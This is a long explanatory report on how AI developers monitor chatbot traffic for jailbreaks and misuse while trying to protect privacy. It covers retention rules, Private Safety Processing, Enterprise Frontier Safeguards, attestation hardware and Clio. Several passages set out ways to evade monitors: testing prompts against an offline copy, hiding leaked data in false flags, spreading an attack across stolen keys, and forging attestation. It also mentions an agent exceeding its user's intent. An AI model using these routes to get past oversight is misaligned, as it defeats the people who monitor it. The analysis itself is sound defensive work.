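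People spending their own money do not seem to read the terms much either, though they may be more careful than students signing up for an experiment. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Neither study involved chatbots. People might read the policy more carefully for a service that they tell about an illness or a divorce, but there is no strong reason to expect this, because reading takes the same effort and users still can't negotiate the terms. King and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that people would need hundreds of hours to read the privacy policies they encounter. Skipping them is a sensible use of time, so it is little evidence of whether people care about privacy.

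Christakis reports that 76% of participants in a UK study of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The figure warrants some caution because he attributes it to one paper in his introduction and a different one later.

### Do people approve of monitoring?

In March 2026 Christakis called the evidence on users' expectations thin. He knew of no large, nationally representative study of what people believe happens to their chats after they press "send". The two large surveys he cites are both from 2024:

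- Consumer Reports, a US consumer organization, surveyed more than 2,000 American adults. Of these, 45% thought that companies running chatbots should never store health information. Fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising.
- Deloitte, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 4,000 American consumers. Among those who used generative AI, 62% were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Respondents named data privacy and security as the main condition for trusting the technology.

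The first result is a problem for any developer that stores all chats, because some will contain health information. But as Christakis describes them, neither survey covered storing chats to catch attackers, using software to scan them for jailbreaks, having staff read the flagged ones, or deciding when to call the police. He also does not give the exact wording of the questions, and small changes in wording can greatly change answers about privacy. The results therefore show that many people dislike storage and commercial use, but not how many would accept storage for safety.

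People's answers would probably depend on which harms the question mentioned. More people would likely say yes if asked whether companies should check chats to stop terrorists from making weapons than if asked whether company staff should be able to read what they tell a chatbot about their health. Both questions could describe the same monitoring system. A fairer question would describe the whole system: software checks every chat, staff read the few that it flags, most of those turn out to be harmless, and the company deletes chats that aren't flagged after 30 days. Researchers could then vary the storage period, the share of false alarms or the chance of a report to the police between groups of respondents, and see which changes reduce support the most.

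A survey would also need separate questions about jailbreak monitoring and violence prevention. Someone who wants OpenAI to warn the police about a planned shooting, as many people did after Tumbler Ridge, may not want the same staff to investigate a student who talked a model into writing an insulting poem. Another user might accept an automatic block on weapon instructions but object to any contact with the police.

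Continued use of a chatbot doesn't show that users approve of monitoring. Hundreds of millions of people keep using chatbots whose terms allow human review, but people who don't know about the review can't approve of it, and those who do know may find the chatbot too useful to give up.

### What businesses did when retention became compulsory

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, businesses had to choose whether to accept a new data retention rule in order to use them. Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for models of this class for 30 days because, it said, some attacks show only across many requests. Forrester told business customers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule covered all traffic, whether they bought the models from Anthropic or from a cloud provider, and overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

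The override applied only to the new models, so a bank with zero data retention could keep that arrangement by using older versions of Claude instead of Fable 5. Nothing changed for customers whose text Anthropic already kept, including everyone on its consumer plans.

Customers with zero retention had to turn storage on before they could use the new models. According to Anthropic, companies that bought directly from it could do this in a single workspace, a part of their account for one team or project, and keep zero retention in the others. On Microsoft's Foundry, customers with zero retention needed a separate subscription. AWS required Bedrock customers to opt in to data sharing by sending a command, because the usual control panel had no setting for it.

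Administrators could also refuse on behalf of a whole company. InfoQ described a rule for AWS accounts that blocked every retention setting except "none", with exceptions for particular accounts that had an approved use and a signed data-processing agreement. The rule soon had another use. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Teams that had opted in during the previous three days had lost the model but still had data sharing switched on, and InfoQ advised them to use the rule to restore zero retention. (Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock.)

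#### Microsoft's restriction

The best-known refusal came from Microsoft, which was offering Fable 5 to customers through Foundry. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* relayed a report by The Verge on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers assessed the retention rule. The concern was about customer data and confidential information. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic immediately commented.

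Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, reported that the restriction on Fable 5 applied to the internal use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that employees could still use Claude models with zero data retention. They could therefore keep using slightly older models while the lawyers read the terms, which is a minor inconvenience for a large company.

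#### Pressure on Anthropic

In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that requiring data logs would be unpopular with customers and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

The week after that report, OpenAI instead announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across related requests while keeping zero retention. Anthropic's customers could now point to a competitor that promised similar protection on better terms.

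On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a system of its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the text in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare, law and retail. It says they generally understood why retention helps security, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers who store the text in their own cloud pay their provider for storage.

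The customers mostly objected to Anthropic holding their text. The new system still checks it for misuse, and Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, a US bank, said his company had helped shape the system because the industry needed it. This is some evidence that large businesses accept monitoring if they control the records. But Anthropic chose which customers to consult and quote, so this evidence cannot show how many others would agree.

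### Is the 30-day rule still in force?

Users do accept monitoring, although some headlines announced that Anthropic had abandoned it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is one example, but the article itself is more careful and explains that the new system would arrive in phases, with zero retention for eligible customers in the meantime. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Anthropic encouraged the headlines' more generous reading in *Made with Fable 5.1*, where it promised customers "complete privacy".

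On 24 November 2026, Anthropic's page on Covered Models still listed a default minimum storage period of 30 days on every platform. Anthropic had added two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to the list of Covered Models on 9 November.

The same page describes the exemption, which has several limits:

- It covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, are not included.
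- A customer has to be eligible. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organizations, and others can apply through a form.
- It covers a customer's own internal business applications.
- It is temporary, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, for example in response to misuse.

A law firm that uses Fable to summarize its own case files could therefore qualify. A start-up that sells a legal chatbot to other firms could not assume its clients were covered, because only certain products may pass the exemption on to customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. AWS gave an end date of 31 December 2026 for Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic gives no date on its own page, where it still wrote in late November that the permanent system would roll out in phases.

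#### Does the stored text leave the cloud provider?

Sources disagree about this, partly because the answer changed. The clearest case is Bedrock.

| Date | Stored text from Fable models on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| June 2026, at launch | Customers had to let AWS keep the text and share it with Anthropic |
| Late July | Anthropic's help page stated that the text stayed in AWS |
| September, with Fable 5.1 | AWS kept the text for human safety review inside its own systems and did not have to share it with Anthropic |

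At the launch, AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS’s data and security boundary" once they opted in. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this removed the main reason for buying models through Bedrock.

It is unclear when this changed, or whether the two companies described the same arrangement differently for a time. A customer relying on a June article could be wrong by September about who held its data. The change did not affect Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the text itself. Anthropic's July page gave no location for text from Foundry.

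### Who has the power to refuse?

At large businesses, administrators could block the 30-day rule, lawyers could delay it, and staff could keep using older models. The businesses could also threaten to spend their money elsewhere. Anthropic changed its offer within three months and said it was responding to customer feedback. OpenAI's announcement probably also influenced the change, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

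Consumers have received nothing similar. Anthropic's exemption is for commercial customers. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible businesses and API customers, and Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to people on the Free plan or the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans. King and colleagues found that companies also usually exclude business customers' data from training by default but include consumers' data.

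Some of this difference is reasonable. A business has signed a contract, can identify its own users and may be able to investigate misuse itself. A developer often knows little about a consumer beyond an email address. An attacker can open a consumer account in minutes, and would choose zero retention if it were offered.

But the people with the most at stake often don't negotiate the terms. A patient whose doctor uses a chatbot depends on the terms the hospital accepted, and employees depend on those their employer accepted. A small charity that helps abuse victims may hold information that is more dangerous to expose than a large retailer's, but have no account manager to ask for an exemption.

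Consumers can switch to some alternatives. King and colleagues mention Proton, a privacy company that keeps no logs of its users' chats, and Tinfoil, which runs models inside secure hardware. People can also run open-weight models at home, but Christakis notes that these are usually less capable and need technical skill. One person's departure has no effect on a company with hundreds of millions of users, but public anger sometimes does. After a backlash, OpenAI removed a feature that let search engines index ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. People could find those chats in search results, but safety review is much harder to see, so they have less to react to.

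### What would acceptable terms state?

Consumers can't negotiate the terms, and an opt-out would exempt attackers from monitoring, so users have to rely more on the terms themselves. The terms should cover at least five questions.

| Question | What the terms should state | What is often missing now |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which uses are for safety, which are for training, and whether flagged chats can train safety models | A setting that shows the safety uses beside the training choice |
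| Period | Separate limits for ordinary chats, flagged chats, chats that a reviewer has cleared, and safety scores | Any separate period for reviewed chats at several companies |
| Readers | Whether staff, contractors or a cloud provider can read chats, and when the police can receive them | Which people can see readable text and which see only scores |
| Notice | A warning before the first message, and a message to the user after someone has read a chat | Both, at most companies |
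| Appeal | How to challenge a ban or a flag, who decides, and what the company deletes if the user is right | Any way to challenge a flag that did not lead to a block or a ban |

The first notice could be short, for example: "Software checks every chat for misuse. If it flags yours, our staff may read it and we may keep it for up to two years." People could read this in about ten seconds and understand it without legal training. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which shows that a company can be this direct and keep its users. The notice could link to the details.

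Telling people afterwards is harder. Christakis recommends that companies notify users, where feasible, when they send a chat for human review, or at least provide a record of who has had access. However, an attacker could use such messages to learn which wording triggers a review. A company could avoid most of this risk by waiting until it has closed the case and then telling the users it has cleared. Some of them would be upset to learn that a stranger had read their chat, but that is a reason to review fewer chats rather than to keep quiet about it.

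An appeal should cover the user's safety score as well as the account. If a reviewer clears the novelist's chat about poison, the company should also correct or delete the score, which could otherwise remain on file for years after the chat is deleted.

Christakis also proposes a "Sealed Mode" to give consumers more choice. A chatbot would have a separate area for subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or pick them at random for quality checks, and it would delete them quickly. Staff could read one only in exceptional cases, under fixed criteria and with a record of the access. Automated checks for emergencies and some kinds of abuse would continue.

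One objection is that attackers would move to the sealed area. Christakis would make it refuse questions on other subjects, which would keep out most requests for help with fraud or hacking. This would work less well for biology and chemistry, where a question about a toxin can pass for a question about a patient. A developer could keep its strictest live classifiers running in the sealed area and give up only the later reading of ordinary chats. The developer would miss some attacks that show only across several conversations, but could measure how many by testing the area with simulated attacks before opening it to the public.

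## Can a developer detect jailbreaks without holding the transcripts?

A developer can look for jailbreaks without holding the transcripts if someone else stores them and lets automated systems read them. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced products built this way in 2026, after business customers objected to 30-day retention. Live checks that store nothing could already run under zero data retention (ZDR), but they cannot compare requests made days or weeks apart, as the new products are meant to do.

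The privacy of such a product depends on where the text is kept, who holds the decryption keys, what reads the text, what information leaves, and who acts on a flag. The table compares OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with two older approaches, Clio (Anthropic's tool for studying broad patterns of use) and checks that run on the user's device.

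| Design | Where the text sits | Who holds the keys | What reads it | What leaves | Who acts on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems | A full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | The customer investigates; OpenAI may restrict the account |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems | The same | The same |
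| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer | Automated monitoring, which the cloud provider runs on some platforms | A report without prompts or replies to the customer; an alert to Anthropic | The customer's security team; Anthropic can still enforce its rules |
| Clio | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Claude | Descriptions of groups of conversations | Anthropic's staff |
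| On-device check | The user's phone or computer | The user | A classifier on the device | A flag, or nothing | The device or the developer |

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August as a way to find patterns across related requests. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) keep the text on their own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

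If the automated systems find a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only a category and a severity level. OpenAI might learn that a bank's account had triggered a severe alert about cyberattacks, without learning what anyone had typed. It can use this to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can check its own records and choose whether to send OpenAI any of the text.

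OpenAI's exception for possible child sexual abuse images still applies. AWS has a similar exception for Amazon Bedrock and may store and review flagged images to decide whether they show abuse.

OpenAI said it would start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. It is unclear whether the white paper has appeared. Neither that article nor IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese report from the same week in late November, mentions one.

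Outsiders need the technical details to judge OpenAI's claim. In practice, software has to decrypt text before searching it for jailbreaks. In its preview, OpenAI did not explain where the decryption happens or what would stop an employee from copying the decrypted text.

Even under ZDR, OpenAI's servers handle readable text while the model writes the reply. A companion product, Private Inference, is meant to hide the text from OpenAI during that time too. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the product in September and announced a test with a small group of customers on 25 November. According to IT之家, OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, participating customers, price or launch date.

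### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November. Eligible organizations can use it on Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

Customers who use EFS must still keep their text for 30 days, but they store it themselves. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers keep prompts and replies with their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. The stored records can also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), so they may contain more than the user saw on screen.

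Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this text so that they can compare new requests with recent ones. Anthropic says they look for, among other things, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. They can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software makes "occasional 15-minute scans". That could mean scans that last 15 minutes or scans every 15 minutes, and the difference affects how soon the customer hears about an attack.

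When the monitor finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. It doesn't contain the prompts or replies. The customer's security team can load the report into the software it already uses to track attacks. Anthropic also gets an alert, but Turow said the company cannot open the related text.

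Who runs the monitor depends on where the customer buys Claude. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs it and the text stays in that provider's environment. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text is in the customer's storage, and that none of their staff can review the text.

The EFS beta covers less than readers of the September announcement might expect. On Claude Platform, it applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard way for a company's software to send text to Claude. Exame reports that it does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. A company that processes a contract with one of these features could wrongly assume that EFS covers the stored copy.

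The temporary ZDR that AWS gives eligible Bedrock customers ends on 31 December 2026. A bank that does not want AWS to keep its text after that will presumably need EFS working by then.

Anthropic equated the "complete privacy" it promised with ZDR. EFS gives the customer more control than storage at Anthropic would. But a thief who broke into the bank's cloud account could find a month of encrypted transcripts from the model under EFS, whereas there would normally be none under ZDR. Customers also have to switch on the protections they want. In September Anthropic listed customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options.

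### How can software read text that its operator cannot?

Encryption usually protects text while it is stored or moving across a network. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, extends that protection to text that a program is using. The server's owner should be unable to read anything inside it, even with full administrator access.

Remote attestation lets a customer check which program is running inside the sealed area before sending it anything. A typical exchange works like this:

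1. The processor sets aside some memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip. The operating system and its administrators see only scrambled data there.
2. As the monitoring program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, known as the measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
3. The customer's computer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a public encryption key that the program has just created.
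4. The customer's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. The random number shows that the report is new, and the measurement should match a version that the customer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the customer's computer encrypts the text with the program's public key. Only the program inside the sealed area can decrypt it.
6. The program reads the text, sends out a flag if it finds misuse, and erases its working copy.

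For stored transcripts, the customer's key service can make the same checks and release the decryption key only to the approved program.

A TEE can also protect the developer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) says that a company running its model on someone else's server risks having it stolen, and that a TEE can guard both the model and the customer's data. Anthropic could in principle run a secret classifier on a bank's servers without letting the bank copy it.

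#### What attestation proves

Attestation is good evidence that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, but no evidence that the program respects privacy. A program that sent every transcript to the developer would get an equally valid signature, so somebody has to inspect the program and confirm that it matches the measurement.

Developers want to keep the details of a jailbreak monitor secret, which makes outside inspection difficult. An attacker with a copy could test different wordings against it in private until one got through. The developer could instead let outsiders inspect only the part that controls what leaves the sealed area. The classifier would stay secret but could send information out only through that part.

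The amount that can leak this way depends on the number of flags as well as their size. Suppose each flag has one of 20 categories and one of 5 severity levels. With 100 possible combinations, a flag can carry log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, less than the 8 bits normally used to store a letter. But a program designed to leak transcripts could encode text in a series of false flags. A thousand flags could carry about 830 letters, enough for a name and a medical diagnosis. Protecting privacy therefore also requires a limit on the number of flags.

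The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems using a device costing less than $1,000 attached to a server's memory. Someone with such keys can forge attestation reports. The attack needs physical access to the server, which outsiders rarely have but the data centre's owner does.

Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy alone. Tetali acknowledges unsolved problems with appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because each new version of the monitor has a new measurement, which customers need to approve before the monitor can read their text. A developer that discovers a dangerous jailbreak will want to update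 the monitor within hours, before anyone has had time to inspect the change.

#### Has anyone outside checked these products?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited an outside audit when it announced its product. OpenAI has said that Private Inference uses attested hardware, but neither its August preview of Private Safety Processing nor Anthropic's September announcement of EFS mentioned such hardware. Unless the companies have technical controls they have not described, customers who want to know that staff cannot read the text have to rely mainly on access settings, logs and contracts.

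Three large customers, Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe, tried EFS before the public beta, and security chiefs from big US banks advised on the design. These companies have the expertise to find problems and good reason to look for them. But they also wanted access to the models, and they have not published any test results.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design is entirely feasible because security companies have long worked from signals instead of raw data. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says verification is the hard part. An auditor could start by trying to extract text from the system as an employee would, and by planting simulated attacks to see how many the monitor catches. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a recall or false-positive rate for these products.

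### Clio: showing people only groups of conversations

Clio protects privacy at a different point. Anthropic keeps the transcripts, but the people who study them normally see only descriptions of large groups. The process has five steps:

1. Claude summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. The system turns each summary into an embedding and groups similar ones.
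3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a description.
4. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private details and arranges the groups under broader headings.

In a 2024 paper, Anthropic tested Clio's usefulness on 19,476 artificial conversations and reported that it reconstructed their mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, Anthropic had Claude look for private information in the text at different stages. This is weaker evidence than an attempt by outsiders to identify people, because a model can miss clues that seem harmless individually. Zaman and Garimella's work on donated chats shows how much such clues can reveal.

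The minimum group size protects attackers as well as ordinary users. If Clio required at least 50 accounts per group, it would discard a group of 30 people in one town who had asked about the same rare disease, but also a group of 20 accounts working together on a cyberattack.

A stricter method, differential privacy, makes this conflict exact. It adds randomness to the results so that no one person's data can change them much. For any possible result,

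P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Suppose a system with ε = 1 has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm when there is no attacker. If one attacker joins, the chance can rise to at most e × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. The system would almost certainly miss the attacker, because the method hides everyone's presence equally well. Clio does not offer this formal guarantee.

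Clio is therefore better at finding trends than individual jailbreaks. It can reveal a kind of misuse that no classifier was built to detect, or a large network of accounts that send similar spam. It can also show that a classifier keeps flagging a harmless group, such as people playing fantasy games. To act against an account, Anthropic has to identify the accounts in a group, which it allows a small number of authorized staff to do in safety investigations.

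### Checking on the user's own device

A monitor could also run on the user's phone or laptop and check a prompt before the device encrypts and sends it. The developer would receive the encrypted text and the monitor's verdict. If a sealed server then generated the reply, no one at the developer could read either side of the conversation.

The main objection to detecting jailbreaks on the user's device is that an attacker controls the device. They could remove the monitor or make it report that every prompt is harmless. They could also test thousands of versions of a harmful request on an offline copy of the monitor until it accepted one. Nobody else would see those attempts, whereas the same attempts on the developer's servers would leave a record of refusals. Businesses that use the API often send requests from their own servers, where a developer cannot require users to install an app.

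On-device checks also raise a civil-liberties problem. In 2021, Apple planned to compare each iPhone photo with a list of known child abuse images before the user uploaded it to Apple's cloud. Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that once a scanner was on people's phones, a government could order the company to search for other material. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A language-model monitor could be easier to redirect than Apple's scanner, because a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting a few sentences of instructions.

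On-device checks work better on company laptops, where the employer controls the software and employees can't easily remove it. They can also warn honest users that a prompt contains a password before they send it.

### What if the customer is the attacker?

The new products work best when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a retailer's API key and uses Claude to attack other companies, the retailer wants to know. Its staff can cancel the key within minutes, and they know better than Anthropic which requests came from their own software. Alerting the customer also works against a rogue employee, unless that employee is on the security team that receives the alert.

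If the customer is the attacker, it learns from the alert that it has been detected. It also controls the storage account that holds the evidence and may be able to delete that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI would still get their own alerts and could close the customer's account based on them. They could also refuse service to a customer that deletes its records early or cuts off the monitor's access.

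Closing the account would not help the people already under attack. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, Anthropic warned affected organizations after investigating what the attackers had done. A developer that received only a category and a severity level would not know whom to warn. It would have to ask the police to get the names from the attacker's storage, if the records still existed.

Eligibility checks make this less likely, because a criminal group would have to pass as an established business. It could still happen, since companies can break the law and a group can buy or imitate a real firm. OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the risk further by reserving these products for customers whose identity and work they have checked in person.

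#### Attacks spread over several customers

Separate storage also makes it harder to detect an attack spread across several companies' accounts. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor reading one customer's records could connect those sessions if they all used that customer's account, but if the attackers had divided the work among keys stolen from ten customers, each customer's records would show only part of it.

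The developer could compare the alerts from the ten accounts, but the requests may not look suspicious enough to trigger an alert until a monitor reads them together. Customers could instead let a sealed program compare embeddings of all their requests. A bank might reasonably hesitate to put information about its requests in the same system as its competitors', even if no person could see it. OpenAI did not say in its preview whether Private Safety Processing can compare one customer's text with another's.

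### Who checks a false alarm?

A developer cannot easily tell whether its monitor made a mistake without seeing the text. Because attacks are so rare, many flags are likely to be wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

OpenAI says a customer that wants to appeal can investigate and share relevant information. This works for a software company whose engineers were testing their own defences, because they could send OpenAI the test plan. But the text that could clear a law firm might be a client's confidential papers, which the firm chose zero data retention to protect and may have no right to disclose. If OpenAI restricts the account on a severity score alone, the firm could have to choose between dropping its appeal and exposing its client's papers.

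Many of Anthropic's customers told it that their own people must review any flags, because strict rules govern who may see material such as legal documents or drug safety reports. These reviewers are also more likely than a reviewer at Anthropic to understand the work, but they may have an interest in clearing their colleagues.

What the customer's reviewers can read is less clear. Abdullahi writes that they review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. But according to Exame, the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly. Both accounts could be right if the reviewers use the transcript ID to find the conversation in the customer's ordinary logs. In that case, a customer that keeps no such logs would know which transcript was flagged but not what happened in it.

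Reviewing flags also takes staff time. Suppose a bank's employees have 200,000 conversations a month and the monitor flags 0.05% of them. Checking those 100 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. A large bank has a team for this, but a clinic with one computer technician may not. CBINEWS quotes Gogia's view that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

False alarms may also last longer. Anthropic does not train its models or classifiers on text from EFS, which protects customers' data but leaves Anthropic without examples of the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor keeps mistaking a drug company's research for weapons work, Anthropic may not find out why unless the drug company sends it an example. The drug company could write an artificial one that triggers the same error without revealing any research.

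### Could a court obtain logs that the customer holds?

A US court could probably order a customer to produce the logs in its storage account. In civil cases, parties must hand over relevant documents in their "possession, custody, or control", and a subpoena can require the same of a company outside the lawsuit. This normally includes text stored with a cloud provider. The protected format that Exame describes could complicate this for EFS, because a customer might argue that it can't produce records it is unable to read. A court might then ask whether the customer could get a readable copy with Anthropic's help.

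The customer also has to stop deleting relevant documents when it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If an employee accuses a bank of discrimination, the bank might need to suspend the 30-day deletion of chats in which managers discussed that employee. Under ZDR, the model provider would normally have no chats to preserve, although the bank might still have copies in its own systems. EFS is therefore worse than ZDR for a customer worried about being sued.

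If the developer is sued, products that leave records with the customer protect customers better than ordinary retention does. In the New York Times' case, the news organizations could demand millions of ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI because it had them all. If thousands of businesses had each held their own records, the news organizations would have had to subpoena them one by one, and each could have objected.

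The newspapers might instead argue that the developer still controls the records, because its software reads them. To decide whether a company controls a document, some US courts ask whether the company has a legal right to it, and others ask whether the company could obtain it in practice. A developer with no key and no contractual right to the text would have a good defence under either test. That defence would be weaker if the developer could change its monitoring software to copy the text out. No court is known to have decided this question for EFS or Private Safety Processing.

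The police could go to the customer, or to the cloud provider if they wanted to keep an investigation secret from the customer. Depending on how the customer has set up its encryption keys, the provider might have only encrypted text to hand over.

### What would it take to protect consumers this way?

Neither product covers ordinary consumer accounts. Most consumers have no business cloud account or encryption service, but a phone could hold the user's key while the developer stored the encrypted chats. The app would check the attestation report automatically and give the key only to an approved monitor. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as consumer services that already process data on sealed servers. It also quotes OpenAI's hope of making conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

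Running the model on suitable hardware for hundreds of millions of people could be expensive. IT之家 quotes Shekar, a member of OpenAI's team, as calling the November test a first step towards private intelligence for everyone and saying that the company is still acquiring confidential-computing capacity to expand it. A developer could start with stored chats, which a sealed monitor can process in batches when the hardware is idle.

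Deciding who should receive the flag is a harder problem. A business can send it to its security team, but a consumer account has only its user, who may be the attacker. The developer would then have to act on the flag's category and severity level, without seeing the text. It could block a reply or switch the user to a weaker model, since a mistake there does limited harm. Before closing an account, it could ask the user to let a reviewer read the flagged conversation. Agreeing could clear an honest user, but an honest user who refused could still lose the account.

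That choice would still put pressure on someone who had written about an illness or an abusive partner. The app could let the user open only the flagged messages, and an independent reviewer could read them and tell the developer only the verdict. To stop an attacker from destroying the evidence, the developer could require that the encrypted chats and a sealed copy of the key be kept for a fixed period, even if the user deletes the app.

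A consumer version would also need a rule for threats to life. OpenAI's reviewers now read a conversation before they decide whether to call the police, and a severity score would be a poor substitute for reading it. The monitor could release a short passage to a reviewer when it detected an immediate threat, but it would release some innocent people's messages by mistake. The developer should tell users about this exception before they start a chat, and publish how often the monitor uses it. An outside inspector would need to confirm that the monitor releases text only for that reason.
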